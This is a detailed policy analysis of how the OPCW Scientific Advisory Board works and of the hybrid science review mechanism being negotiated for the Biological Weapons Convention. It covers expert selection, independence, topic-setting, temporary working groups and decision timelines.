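# The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board as a Model for Science Advice under the Biological Weapons Convention

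## How the OPCW board works and why the BWC has no equivalent

The Scientific Advisory Board ("the Board") consists of 25 independent experts who advise the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) on developments in science. The OPCW, an international body in The Hague with its own inspectors, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Biological and toxin weapons fall under an older treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, which has no such organisation or scientific board. Following a 2022 decision, the states that belong to the BWC (its "states parties") have been negotiating over a science body of their own. Diplomats and outside experts repeatedly cite the Board, sometimes as a model and sometimes as a warning. During the August 2026 round of talks, for instance, Andrea Leisewitz of the Board spoke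 at a side event on how to design the new body, according to the programme from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

Much of the difference between the treaties is due to when they were negotiated. Negotiators finished the BWC in 1971 and the CWC in 1992. *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, The Trench's history of the Board's origins, lists what had changed in between: the Cold War had ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Iraq's war with Iran had shown what chemical weapons still did to soldiers and civilians. An inspected treaty with a permanent organisation behind it was possible in 1992 but not in 1971.

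### The Board in the chemical treaty

The OPCW has three organs. All member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year. Forty-one of them sit on the Executive Council, which handles business between sessions. The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, does the daily work, including inspections. If the Conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it can decide by a two-thirds majority after a delay of 24 hours.

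Article VIII, paragraph 21(h) of the CWC requires the Conference to direct the Director-General to establish the Board, "to enable him" to give "specialized advice in areas of science and technology" to the Conference, the Executive Council or individual states. Formally, the Board advises only the Director-General, who then advises the states. The paragraph also requires the Board's members to be "independent experts" and leaves the terms of their appointment to the Conference.

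Paragraph 45 makes the Director-General responsible for running the Board. According to The Trench, the Director-General appoints members for their scientific expertise after consulting the states, and may also set up temporary working groups of specialists on particular questions. The states therefore decide to have a Board and set its terms, but an international official chooses its members.

The Conference adopted the Board's terms of reference on 5 December 1997 and amended them on 2 December 2004 (OPCW, *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board*, 2011). The Board has 25 members, up from 20 originally. Members serve three years, can serve a second term, and elect their chair every year.

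In a typical cycle of advice, the Director-General asks the Board a question, such as which riot control agents (tear gas and the like) states have to declare, which the Board answered in March 2017. The Board discusses its questions in session and adopts a report. The Director-General responds in writing, and the states take note of the response. According to the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board Documents*, the Board's report of 1 September 2023 had a response by 27 September, while its report of 12 November 2020 did not receive one until 10 February 2021. The Board also writes a broad survey of science for each Review Conference, the meeting about every five years at which the parties examine how the treaty is working.

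States' role in this process is deliberately small. In remarks included in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-First Session* (2021), Veronika Stromšíková, then the OPCW's director of strategy and policy, said that states take no direct part in the Board's dialogue with the Director-General beyond noting his response, in order to protect the Board's independence. This keeps governments out of drafting the advice, but they remain free to ignore it, because "noting" a document in diplomatic usage commits them to nothing. Stromšíková also called the Board the only advisory board with its own provision in a disarmament convention.

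### How the Board got into the treaty

France first proposed a scientific council in 1987, in the Geneva committee that was negotiating the CWC. According to The Trench, France argued that new science could undermine the treaty's verification system, so the future organisation would need scientists to keep it up to date. Two years later France added that science stands above national interests and could provide an objective assessment. Neither version was detailed, which probably helped while the whole treaty was still in outline, because there was little for anyone to oppose. Meanwhile, delegations were bringing in chemists from universities and industry to work on weapons destruction and inspections, and all the negotiators came to see how useful such experts were.

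As the text became more concrete, the question of whether the Director-General or the states would control the Board caused trouble. The drafters deliberately left this unclear, so each delegation could read the text its own way and sign. Katie Smallwood, in a doctoral dissertation on expert advice in the CWC, calls this technique "constructive ambiguity".

A Preparatory Commission worked from January 1993 to April 1997 to get the OPCW ready, but failed to agree on terms of reference for the Board. The treaty broke the deadlock, because after April 1997 the parties had a legal duty to create a Board and a newly appointed Director-General needed one. The Conference's first session, in May 1997, handed the unresolved issues to facilitators, and the second session adopted the terms in December. The budget would cover only travel and daily expenses for one meeting a year, and any further meeting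 had to be held at no cost to the OPCW. The Board first met in September 1998.

Some important negotiating states, including Iran and Russia, had not ratified the CWC in time for the first session. Both have recently raised objections in the BWC talks. One can only guess whether they would have slowed the Board down if they had joined earlier, but the BWC's negotiators have no comparable period in which to settle the details.

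The order of events seems the more useful lesson. For the CWC, states first agreed on the principle and made it binding, and only then had to settle the awkward details. The Trench treats these as two separate stages of consensus-building, and the BWC has never completed the first. It came closest between the mid-1990s and 2001, when an Ad Hoc Group negotiated a protocol that would have created an organisation for the prohibition of biological weapons. Even the last draft did not establish a scientific board, but left the new organisation's members to decide later whether to create one. The talks collapsed shortly after that draft circulated in May 2001, so the protocol was not adopted and the organisation was never created.

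### What the BWC has instead

Article XII of the BWC requires reviews of the treaty to take account of new scientific and technological developments. In practice, this happens about every five years, at a Review Conference. The CWC places a similar obligation on its own Review Conferences, but the BWC lacks a standing body of experts to prepare the material.

States have tried to fill the gap with meetings. The programme for 2018 to 2020 (United Nations, 2019) included an annual two-day Meeting of Experts on science and technology, open to all parties. The chair rotated each year among regional groups. Two days a year is enough for presentations and perhaps a good discussion of one or two of them, but hardly enough for a group to study a question, test its conclusions and write them up.

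The BWC's permanent staff is also small. Its Implementation Support Unit, a United Nations office in Geneva, began with three full-time posts after the 2006 Review Conference and gained a fourth for 2023 to 2027. Those four people have to support every part of the treaty, whereas at the OPCW a senior science policy officer in the Secretariat acts as the Board's secretary.

The BWC also has no Director-General to ask the questions, pick the experts or reply to their reports, so an exact copy of the OPCW's Board would have no one to advise. A BWC science body would have to deal directly with the states, whereas the OPCW's arrangement keeps such contact to a minimum.

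### The mechanism under negotiation

In 2022, the Ninth Review Conference decided to develop a mechanism to follow new science and technology relevant to the treaty, assess the implications and advise the parties. It asked a new Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention to recommend a mechanism instead of creating one itself. The group is open to all parties and also has to cover verification, confidence-building, national legislation, assistance to victims of an attack and the treaty's institutions. It had fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, and the Conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, and it has no equivalent of the CWC's vote after 24 hours.

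The negotiators have settled on a hybrid model, which joins a body open to all states with a small expert committee. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated October 2025, sets out the two standing bodies in detail:

| | Review Group | Reporting Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One expert from each state party that wishes to nominate | Up to 25 independent experts |
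| Who decides on them | The nominating state | The Review Conference, from states' nominees |
| Regular meetings | Four days a year | Two meetings of three days a year |
| Task | A first, general review of the assigned topics | Findings and recommendations on the same topics |

The draft's Reporting Committee resembles the Board and would also have 25 members. The draft also allows for temporary working groups. The Review Group, which is meant to make the process inclusive, has no counterpart at the OPCW. States have argued at length over who should sit in either body. In August 2026, negotiators changed the route of the advice from that draft, agreeing that the Review Group would report to the states each year and that a five-year compilation would go to the Review Conference.

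Under the October 2025 draft, the BWC mechanism would advise but have no authority over policy. States' regular contributions would pay for its meetings and three new posts in the support unit. The mechanism would rest on a conference decision, and its mandate would come up for renewal at the next Review Conference, which could decline to renew it. The OPCW board does not face renewal, since removing it would require amending a treaty.

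The 2022 Conference decided, in consecutive paragraphs, to develop the science mechanism and a mechanism for international cooperation and assistance under Article X, which gives parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. The October 2025 draft gives the cooperation mechanism a 20-state steering group and a voluntary fund. The mechanism stems from a long-running dispute in which importing countries want to challenge export refusals and exporting countries want to keep those decisions for themselves.

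The link between the two decisions is political, but it also shows in how they are drafted. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by CBW Events, describes delegates reordering paragraphs in August 2026 so that the two decisions would mirror each other. Because of this link, a dispute about aid money can hold up a science body. On the first day of the session, the Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute to the cooperation fund if the European Union could not pay into it. The next day, the United States objected to letting the fund accept money from donors that are not states parties.

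### Where the negotiation stands

In December 2024, states came close to setting up both mechanisms early. According to an article on Longterm Wiki, Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the Working Group, circulated a proposal to set them up with provisional mandates. A Special Conference could then have established them well before the Review Conference due in 2027. Russia blocked the plan. The draft report of the 2024 BWC Meeting of States Parties, the treaty's yearly gathering, lists two more Working Group sessions and the next yearly meeting for 2025, but no Special Conference.

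Delegations went back to drafting the report paragraph by paragraph. By the end of the seventh session, in December 2025, they had agreed on about half of the draft, according to CBW Events (2025). *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the support unit put the share at 93.5 per cent at the close of the ninth session, in August 2026. The latest version from that session, the seventh revision, went out on 27 August.

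The percentage somewhat overstates the progress. It counts text that delegations accepted only in informal talks as well as text they accepted in formal session, and on the first day in August several delegations declined to formally confirm wording they had already approved informally. Even formal agreement is provisional until delegations adopt the whole report. The chair had also set aside some of the hardest subjects: the role of consensus in the new bodies, economic sanctions, and the powers of the yearly Meeting of States Parties. Two of these three would directly affect how a science mechanism operates.

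The tenth session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is scheduled to run until 11 December (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*, 2026). These are the last five working days in the group's mandate. In a video message on the opening day, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates to agree on the report that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if delegates agree, some decisions could be delayed. Meyer told them in August that a decision that only started another process might have to wait for the 2032 Review Conference, and that they might therefore need to word some decisions so that the 2027 Review Conference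 could put them into effect at once.

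## Choosing the experts and keeping them independent

A science body for the BWC could be small and selective, like the Board, or open to an expert from every state that wants to send one. States were proposing both kinds years before the present talks began. A small body would need someone to choose its members, and the BWC has no official with that job.

### A small board or an open body

The Russian Federation's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2016) proposed a Scientific Advisory Committee of provisionally 20 people serving five-year terms. The BWC's states form three regional groups (the Non-Aligned Movement and other states, the Western Group and the Eastern European Group), and each group would agree on its own share of the members. Russia left the shares blank, but mentioned that an existing 20-member committee at BWC conferences divides its seats 10, 6 and 4. The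 paper draws on lessons from the Board, and notes that the OPCW enlarged the Board to include more regions and fields of expertise. In effect, Russia borrowed the Board's approximate size and its use of independent experts, but gave the regional groups the role in choosing members that the Director-General has at the OPCW.

In 2019 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed a forum of 21 experts, seven from each regional group, also for five years. The support unit would keep a roster of up to 20 more specialists per group. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, point out that equal shares do not reflect the number of countries in each group.

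Other states preferred an open body. In 2016 the United States suggested that every state could nominate experts, though probably only one or two each, to keep the group manageable. The United Kingdom proposed a group of government experts, and Finland, Norway and Sweden also favoured open nomination. Sweden went from backing an open process in 2016 to backing a closed one in 2019, so at least some of these preferences were negotiable.

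Revill and colleagues' study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is the best available evidence of what states wanted before the Working Group existed. They reviewed 20 science advisory bodies outside the BWC, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies, examined past proposals and sent an anonymous survey to all 183 states parties. Of the 42 that replied, 39 called a science review mechanism important or essential. On membership, 23 favoured limited participation and 12 favoured some kind of open participation. Both the Western and the non-aligned respondents were divided, so the disagreement did not follow the usual lines between regional groups.

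These figures need some caution because fewer than a quarter of the parties chose to answer. The Western Group supplied 17 of the 42 replies, almost as many as the much larger non-aligned group, which supplied 18. A few governments sent conflicting answers from different departments, and the researchers had to ask them to reconcile the differences. Revill and colleagues call the results illustrative and not statistically significant.

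The case for a small group is mostly practical. Twenty-odd people cost less to bring together, and they have time to learn how the treaty works, but they cannot cover all of biology. The Board has the same problem with chemistry and has dealt with it through guest speakers, temporary working groups and joint workshops with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. An open group covers more fields and more countries, and gives scientists more chance to learn from each other. But governments can send whomever they like, and one interviewee warned that such meetings can look like "a political endeavour". Some states object to a small group on principle, however efficient it is. One survey reply insisted that every party has the right to join any discussion under the treaty.

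That last view probably explains the move to a hybrid better than any argument about good advice. Decisions need consensus, so a 23 to 12 majority for a small body achieves little if even one of the twelve objects to exclusion on principle. Revill and colleagues had suggested combining the two models, and the design now under negotiation does so with an open Review Group and a small Reporting Committee. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, considers this a sensible division of labour. It expects the large group to gather a wealth of material that is unlikely to be concise enough for policymakers, and the small one to sort and condense it. But the Review Group would have only four days of regular meetings a year, so it will be that useful only if its members do a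 good deal of work at home.

### Who picks the committee

At the OPCW, states nominate candidates and the Director-General selects among them for technical competence and geographical spread. Someone interviewed by Revill and colleagues noted that nomination by states can limit the pool, since a good scientist whom no government nominates cannot be selected. The World Health Organization has formed some of its advisory bodies through open calls, which let scientists apply directly. Forman and colleagues recommend a compromise for the BWC, in which governments keep the right to nominate but find their nominees through open calls at home.

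Someone has to choose a balanced committee from a long list of names and leave most of them off. The OPCW's Director-General can do this without asking every government for its consent. Russia's 2016 plan for the BWC would have given the task to the regional groups, with the President of the Review Conference liaising between them. It also suggested someone from Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory as an adviser on the mix of expertise. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft gave the decision to the Review Conference, after consultations among the states. The President would help to set up the mechanism and would fill any vacancies. The draft kept, almost word for word, Russia's description of suitable members as "eminent persons" from universities, companies, military organisations and elsewhere.

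A Review Conference has to review the whole treaty, so it is poorly suited to comparing the publication records of perhaps a hundred scientists. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by February 2026 support was growing among delegates for a two-step procedure. States would nominate candidates well in advance. The chair of the mechanism would consult governments and compile a list of "members-elect", which the Review Conference would adopt as a package. The chair would have part of the Director-General's role, but not the power to make the final choice.

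It also creates a timing problem, because the chair has to be in office before the conference that creates the mechanism. The text that delegates discussed in August 2026 makes this harder by having the Review Group appoint the chair each year from among its own members, much as the Board elects its own chair. If the 2027 Review Conference set up the mechanism and everyone followed these steps literally, governments would have 60 days to name their experts to the Review Group, which would then meet and choose a chair. The chair would draw up the list of members-elect, and the list would go to the next Review Conference, in 2032. The Reporting Committee would then begin work five years after states had agreed to create it.

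No one intends this, and a special rule for the first round would prevent it. The October 2025 draft had such a rule for the chair, whom a Special Conference would appoint for the first year. With no Special Conference in prospect, the 2027 Review Conference could appoint the first chair, but somebody else would have to collect the names beforehand, and the conference's President-designate seems the obvious person to do it. CBW Events also sees a strong case for a one-off arrangement, but notes that many delegations want the committee's members to come from the Review Group, which would then have to exist early too.

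The October draft was inconsistent about where the committee's members would come from. One paragraph drew them from the Review Group, to which each state sends one expert, while another let each state offer the Review Conference "one or more" candidates. The difference affects the committee's quality because, if the Review Group is the only pool, a country with thirty outstanding virologists can offer only one of them, and a government that picked its Review Group member for diplomatic skill has nobody else to put forward.

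Adopting the list as a package is risky because, if the conference acts by consensus, a government that dislikes one name can hold up all of them or demand something in return for letting them through. Delegates asked in February what would happen if the conference failed to agree, and nobody had a settled answer. They agreed that the committee should have "up to 25" members instead of exactly 25, which might allow it to start with some seats empty.

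### Terms and vacancies

The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft copied the Board's renewable three-year terms as its general rule, but added a lottery to give some of the first members two-year terms so that they would not all leave together. Three-year terms cause little trouble at the OPCW because the Director-General can make appointments between conferences. The Director-General can also make exceptions to the three-year term. According to Revill and colleagues, he had extended five members' terms by late 2009 because of concern about "a severe gap" in the Board's expertise.

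A Review Conference has no such freedom. If it appoints the committee in 2027, the two-year terms end in 2029 and the three-year terms in 2030, but the next conference is not due until 2032. Perhaps because of this, the draft left the length of a member's term blank in the paragraph that deals specifically with it. Five-year terms, as in the 2016 and 2019 plans, would fit the calendar, but then the whole committee could change at once. Staggering five-year appointments would mean letting some members serve ten years. Alternatively, the yearly Meeting of States Parties could make appointments, if states ever agree to let it.

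Vacancies raise the same problem on a smaller scale, and here the negotiators have made more progress. In February they were considering two options. Either the state whose expert had left could send another, or the chair could appoint someone. Many delegations disliked the first option because it treats the seat as the government's property. It would also give a government a reason to pressure an expert to resign if the expert's views embarrassed it. In August the negotiators settled on a different procedure. The Review Conference would approve up to ten reserve candidates along with the committee, the support unit would tell states about any vacancy, and the states would meet informally, possibly online to save money, to choose a replacement from the reserves.

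This prevents any one government from replacing its own expert at will, but it leaves the choice to all governments together, and they may agree less than they appear to. According to the United Nations transcript of the 21 August meeting, the United States asked that replacements come from the Review Group, and Russia answered that the reserves need not belong to it. The United States withdrew its amendment, but said it had understood the reserve list differently and would have to look again at the related text.

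### How close experts are to their governments

Even the Board's appointment system has not prevented close ties with governments. Katie Smallwood's 2009 dissertation, quoted by Revill and colleagues, found that some members had "maintained or developed very close relationships with their national delegations". The finding covers only about the Board's first decade, and a close relationship does not necessarily mean taking instructions. Some contact is useful because, as Forman and colleagues observe, international advisory bodies have little access to decision-makers in capitals and depend on delegations to pass on their advice. Still, if some members had close ties to their delegations despite being chosen by an international official, members chosen by the delegations themselves are likely to be closer from the start.

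Delegations have long agreed that the BWC's experts should serve in a personal capacity. However, the October 2025 draft also calls members of the Review Group "expert representatives" of the states that nominate them, which does not fit that principle. Its safeguards are still fairly complete. Members would have to disclose any conflict of interest to the chair, who would inform the other members and could ask the person to stand aside. The chair and vice-chairs could dismiss a member who broke the code of conduct.

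By August 2026 delegates were arguing over one sentence, which said that each member "should" submit a statement of conflicts of interest to the support unit. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* records the dispute. Meyer, who was chairing, repeatedly asked what would happen to an expert who lied, and whether the expert or the government would be blamed. Cuba said that nobody could verify such statements. Russia considered them unnecessary because the nominating state already vouches for its expert, and feared that others would use groundless accusations to block the experts' work. Canada replied that scientists make these declarations all the time, and the United States said that declaring an interest helps readers judge the advice and does not disqualify anyone.

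Both sides cited the chemical treaty. India said that experience there may have led to concerns about the politicisation of conflicts of interest, and proposed making the statements voluntary. Poland, citing its experience with the OPCW, pointed out that the Board has a stricter rule, which even invites members to report each other's conflicts, and said it had seen no state abuse the rule. Panama added that under the Board's rule a member with a conflict may have to withdraw from the activity concerned. Poland's evidence is more specific, because India named no case.

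Russia's argument also overlooks that the other delegations worry most about influence from the nominating government, which can hardly guarantee an expert's independence from itself. But a declaration would not help much with this either. It would easily reveal shares in a vaccine company, but would probably miss the friendly, habitual contact that Smallwood described. The more useful amendments dealt with timing and consequences. France wanted declarations before appointment, so that states could reconsider a choice, Peru wanted them throughout the term, and the United Kingdom suggested reviewing the membership of anyone who filed an inaccurate one. Delegates reached no agreement that day. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has sat on advisory committees, thinks that the threat to an expert's reputation and future funding gives even an unenforced declaration some force.

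Funding members' participation is a less contentious safeguard. In February delegates agreed that states' regular contributions would pay for members of the Reporting Committee to take part, much as the OPCW pays for its Board, so that they would not depend on their own governments to pay their travel to Geneva. The October draft included no such funding for the Review Group, whose members would presumably rely on their governments or on sponsors. Sponsorship already matters a great deal in these talks, and 33 experts from developing countries attended the August session through a programme funded by five states and the European Union. Even with travel paid for, the state would normally still pay the salary of a member from a defence laboratory, whom the draft expressly allows.

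### Geographical and gender balance

Almost everyone wants a committee with technical expertise, geographical diversity and a broad range of disciplines. In the UNIDIR survey, 39 of 41 states rated technical expertise important or essential, and 37 of 40 said the same of geographical representation. With 25 seats, these aims compete. Research on World Health Organization committees, cited by Revill and colleagues, found that very specialised fields have few experts worldwide, so a strict regional balance can exclude the people a committee most needs. Forman and colleagues would also add epidemiologists, engineers, forensic scientists, specialists in artificial intelligence, social scientists and ethicists to the biologists, along with people who can explain science to diplomats. They nevertheless think regional and gender balance makes a committee more credible, because governments find it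 harder to dismiss a conclusion shared by experts from very different countries.

The 2016 and 2019 plans gave each regional group a number of seats. The members-elect procedure has no such quota, as far as delegates have described it, so the chair would have to rely on whatever the text says about geographic balance. Disagreements over a few words of that text are therefore more important than they look.

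In February 2026 many delegations pressed for language on equitable geographical and gender representation, and the United States wanted all of it removed. When the debate resumed on 18 August, Niger asked for "reflecting equitable geographical representation", explaining that "with due reflection of" required only an effort, not a result. Cuba, South Africa, Panama and others backed Niger and also wanted "gender balance". Meyer reminded delegates that this was standard UN language. Russia and Iran preferred to speak of equal opportunities for men and women, and China could accept either version. The United States, when asked, said it could not join a consensus.

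A small group tried again on the last day of the session, but its compromise satisfied neither Spain nor Panama. Spain said that "gender balance" was already a concession and refused to dilute it further, while Panama would not accept a text that left out geography. According to the United Nations transcript, Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if no one from his country was in the room when experts met to discuss the outbreaks it so often suffers. Pakistan, which was coordinating the science text, asked to leave the wording open for further consultations.

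## Deciding what the experts study and setting up temporary groups

The OPCW's Director-General gives the Scientific Advisory Board most of its questions. The OPCW's *Report of the Twentieth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2013) contains an example. The Secretariat had drawn up a list of riot control agents that states had declared, scientists had studied or companies were selling. The Director-General asked the Board whether the list was right, whether the criteria behind it were sound, and which chemicals to add or remove. Some members worked on the answer by correspondence, and the OPCW published their advice in May 2014.

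Chemists can answer a question like that, but other questions have suited the Board less well. According to a 2001 workshop paper cited by Revill and colleagues, people had come to see the Board as a "dumping ground" for awkward issues that only seemed technical. To guard against this, the European Union's science advisers first write a scoping paper to check that scientists can reasonably answer what officials want to know.

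The Board also proposes topics itself. Its 2016 workshop on chemical forensics seems to have led to the working group on investigative science that began meeting in 2018. Secretariat staff help too. In 2013, Jonathan Forman of the Secretariat asked the Board which search terms to use in monitoring new research and what should trigger a closer look. He pointed out that following a known technology differs from finding one that nobody has thought to search for.

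The BWC has no Director-General to put questions to experts, and very few staff to identify which questions need study. According to the International Science Council (2025), it has relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions from national delegations.

### Who could choose topics for the BWC

Revill and colleagues list five possibilities, which states could combine:

| Who chooses | Advantage | Drawback |
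|---|---|---|
| The yearly Meeting of States Parties | Can respond to events each year | States have to spot issues early, turn them into answerable questions and agree on them |
| The Review Conference | Can set overall objectives | Little room for anything new for five years, and topics may be lost if the conference fails |
| An intermediary body | Can add topics between meetings and improve the questions | None listed |
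| The chairs of the yearly meetings, with the support unit | Flexible, and helps to turn states' concerns into scientific questions | The unit may need a scientist |
| The experts, within a framework set by states | Flexible, with questions that science can answer | May be politically impossible |

Russia has raised the idea of an intermediary body. One drawback is that states would have to agree on who sits on it.

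In the UNIDIR survey, 33 of 37 states thought it important or essential that states parties help to set priorities, and 33 of 39 thought the same about the experts. States therefore widely supported sharing the choice of topics, but they agreed less on what the topics should be. All 41 states that answered wanted the body to cover the risks of new science, while only 28 of 40 thought it important or essential to cover international cooperation. The regional groups differed sharply on cooperation, with 16 of 17 non-aligned respondents calling it important or essential, against 7 of 16 Western ones. Control over the agenda therefore matters, because it could tilt the body towards weapons risks or towards sharing technology.

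The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft combined several of the options. The Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the yearly meeting could assign specific topics within them. States and the experts could both propose topics, and a member could add any item within the mandate to the agenda of the body he or she served on.

By August 2026 the text had changed. According to the United Nations transcript, Meyer read out a version on 18 August in which the Review Group would discuss topics assigned by the Review Conference and "any additional topic approved by state parties". Delegates agreed on the paragraph three days later. The wording he read out would allow new topics between conferences, but it no longer includes the yearly meeting, and the sentence does not specify how or where states would approve those topics.

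### Temporary working groups at the OPCW

The Board meets too rarely to study a difficult subject in depth, so it relies on temporary working groups. Hotchkiss and Clapham's *Temporary working groups of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* describes how they work. The Director-General asks for a group and writes its terms of reference in consultation with its chair. Its members come from both inside and outside the Board. The group meets several times over a fixed period, often two years, then presents its findings to the Board and closes. The Director-General considers what to do with the findings.

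The group on chemical forensics, for example, had 17 members from 15 countries, seven from the Board and ten from outside it. Its two-year mandate covered current methods, common standards, the likely effect of machine learning, and ways to build up the OPCW's own forensic capabilities.

The groups' funding is less secure than their mandates. The OPCW's budget was originally meant to cover only one Board meeting a year, and the OPCW's list of Board documents includes appeals for voluntary contributions to the Board's trust fund in 2015, 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2022. Presumably much of that money goes to the groups.

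| Group | Period | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence of chemistry and biology | 2011–2013 | Report, June 2014 |
| Education and outreach | 2012–2014 | Report, November 2014, with activities for the OPCW and states |
| Verification | 2013–2015 | Report, June 2015, covering remote monitoring, satellite images and open sources |
| Investigative science and technology | 2018–2019 | Report, December 2019, on methods for investigations |
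| Analysis of biotoxins | 2021–2023 | Report, April 2023, naming the nine most relevant toxins |
| Chemical forensics | From January 2024, for two years | Summaries of five meetings by August 2025 |
| Artificial intelligence | First met April 2025 | Report, March 2026 |

The group on artificial intelligence worked unusually quickly. It met for three days each in April, June and September 2025, and its report is dated 3 March 2026, less than eleven months after its first meeting. The groups on investigative science and biotoxins each took nearly two years from first meeting to report.

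The group most relevant to the BWC studied the convergence of chemistry and biology. Biologists can increasingly make chemicals with living cells, and chemists can make biological molecules without them, so a weapon might fall under both treaties or be missed by the controls of both. The group examined both kinds of production and their possible benefits, such as better protective equipment, detectors and medical treatment.

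At its third meeting, in April 2013, the group heard from Joel Cherry of Amyris, a company that had engineered yeast to turn sugar into farnesene, an ingredient of fuels, lubricants and cosmetics. Cherry explained that this had taken a great deal of money and time. The company had to modify the yeast's DNA repeatedly, test each version in the laboratory and then prove the process in a pilot plant. His account is useful for assessing weapons risks because it suggests that success in a laboratory may be a long way from large-scale production. However, it describes only one company's experience, and using a poison as a weapon would require far less material than supplying fuel.

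When the Board discussed the group's work in June, members raised a more specific worry that someone might produce ricin, a plant poison, in tissue cultures and so avoid leaving the traces that inspectors normally look for. The group added this to its topics and also agreed to look at whether engineered enzymes could produce chemicals that the CWC controls.

At the same session, Piers Millett of the BWC's support unit told the Board that the two treaties increasingly rest on the same science, and the Board encouraged joint activities with his unit. So the OPCW has already studied part of the BWC's subject, but from the point of view of chemical weapons inspectors. A BWC group would have to ask other questions, for instance about agents that infect people and spread.

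The Director-General had expected the group's final report by the end of 2013, but it came out in June 2014. A group of busy specialists can finish half a year late even when an organisation supports its work.

### Temporary groups in the BWC draft

The negotiators adopted the idea of temporary groups from the OPCW early on and have argued since about how to set them up. Under the October 2025 draft, the Reporting Committee could recommend a group, and the mechanism's chair could then propose it to all states in writing. If no state objected by a deadline (a "silence procedure"), the group could start once it had enough money. But the draft required another silence procedure to approve the members, so a government that had accepted the topic could still delay the group by objecting to a proposed member.

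The draft limited each group to 15 members, two fewer than the OPCW's group on chemical forensics. It also required the mechanism's chair or one of its two vice-chairs to lead each group. In mid-2013 the OPCW ran three groups at once, each with its own chair. The BWC mechanism could run three only if the chair and both vice-chairs each led one while also running the Review Group and the Reporting Committee.

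In February 2026, according to CBW Events, delegates agreed to fund temporary groups from a mixture of regular and voluntary contributions. They also agreed on 60 days' notice before a new group meets, but the group's members can shorten that period. This avoids the need to define an emergency, which delegates would have faced under an earlier proposal for "emergency meetings".

Delegations could not agree on who may create a group. Some wanted only a Review Conference to do it, while others wanted to allow the yearly meeting as well. They also disagreed about the silence procedure, partly because nobody could explain who would approve the spending. In August they settled on a paragraph under which groups "may be established for a specific time". This limits how long a group lasts, as at the OPCW, but leaves open who would establish it.

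### Who may decide between Review Conferences

This reflects a wider dispute over whether any meeting other than a Review Conference may take decisions for the BWC. Russia, Iran and Cuba resisted references to the yearly meeting when delegates discussed the science text on 18 August. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia argued that Article XII gives the Review Conference the job of considering new science, and that the article has not changed. Other delegations have defended consensus more generally as the basis of multilateral diplomacy.

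Their opponents say science moves too fast for this. Panama argued that five years is too long to wait for news of relevant developments, and pointed out that nobody proposes waiting that long to approve cooperation projects. This is a strong point, because the October 2025 draft has the yearly meeting approve the cooperation programme, and it is hard to see why that meeting could not also approve a topic for study.

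The argument from Article XII is weaker than it looks because the article does not forbid other meetings from considering new science, and states held their yearly expert meetings on the subject without amending the treaty.

States have also taken decisions between Review Conferences, though the precedents vary in strength. The strongest is from 2017, when the yearly meeting adopted a work programme after the previous year's Review Conference had failed to agree on one and handed it the task. This shows that the yearly meeting can settle matters of substance when a Review Conference tells it to. The report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) records a decision on which meetings to hold in 2026, but that was only organisational. In May 2021, during the pandemic, states used a written silence procedure, but according to a United Nations document, only to send some technical recommendations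 to later meetings for formal approval.

The objectors would lose little by allowing yearly decisions, because the yearly meeting also works by consensus and any of them could still block a topic or a group there. They may be more concerned about the precedent, since a meeting that makes decisions on science every year could later be given a role in verification or compliance disputes.

The negotiators have avoided the problem with ambiguous wording. When the United States tried to insert the "Meeting of States Parties" into a paragraph on 18 August, Meyer suggested writing just "States Parties", which he said "solves a problem". Three days later, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia accepted a paragraph on replacing experts except for the words "or at the Meeting of States Parties". The agreed version has states meeting "informally" instead. The CWC's negotiators used the same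 kind of ambiguity to get the Board into their treaty, but the OPCW then had a Director-General who could settle the matter in practice. The BWC will have nobody to do this if its members disagree in 2029 about how "states parties" approve a topic.

### An illustration: a new technique in December 2028

Suppose the next Review Conference ends in December 2027. A year later, just after the 2028 annual meeting, a laboratory publishes a new way to make a dangerous virus. How soon could a group of specialists begin to study it?

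The OPCW's Director-General could ask for a group immediately, but three to nine months seems a realistic estimate for setting one up. The chemical forensics group's mandate began on 1 January 2024, and the group first met on 25 March. For the investigative science group, the OPCW published the questions in May 2017 and the summary of the first meeting in February 2018.

For the BWC, we assume that each silence procedure takes a month, that states approve the members separately (as in the October 2025 draft), that the group gives the full 60 days' notice, and that the money is available.

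| Route | Wait for a decision | First meeting |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW: the Director-General asks | None | March to September 2029 |
| BWC: the chair proposes and no state objects | One month | April 2029 |
| BWC: the yearly meeting decides | Twelve months | March 2030 |
| BWC: only a Review Conference decides | Four years | March 2033 |

On these assumptions, the silence procedure is about as fast as the OPCW's process. But a single objection would stop it, and the chair would then have to wait for whichever meeting had the power to decide. At the OPCW, a state that dislikes a topic can complain to the Director-General but has no formal way to stop the group.

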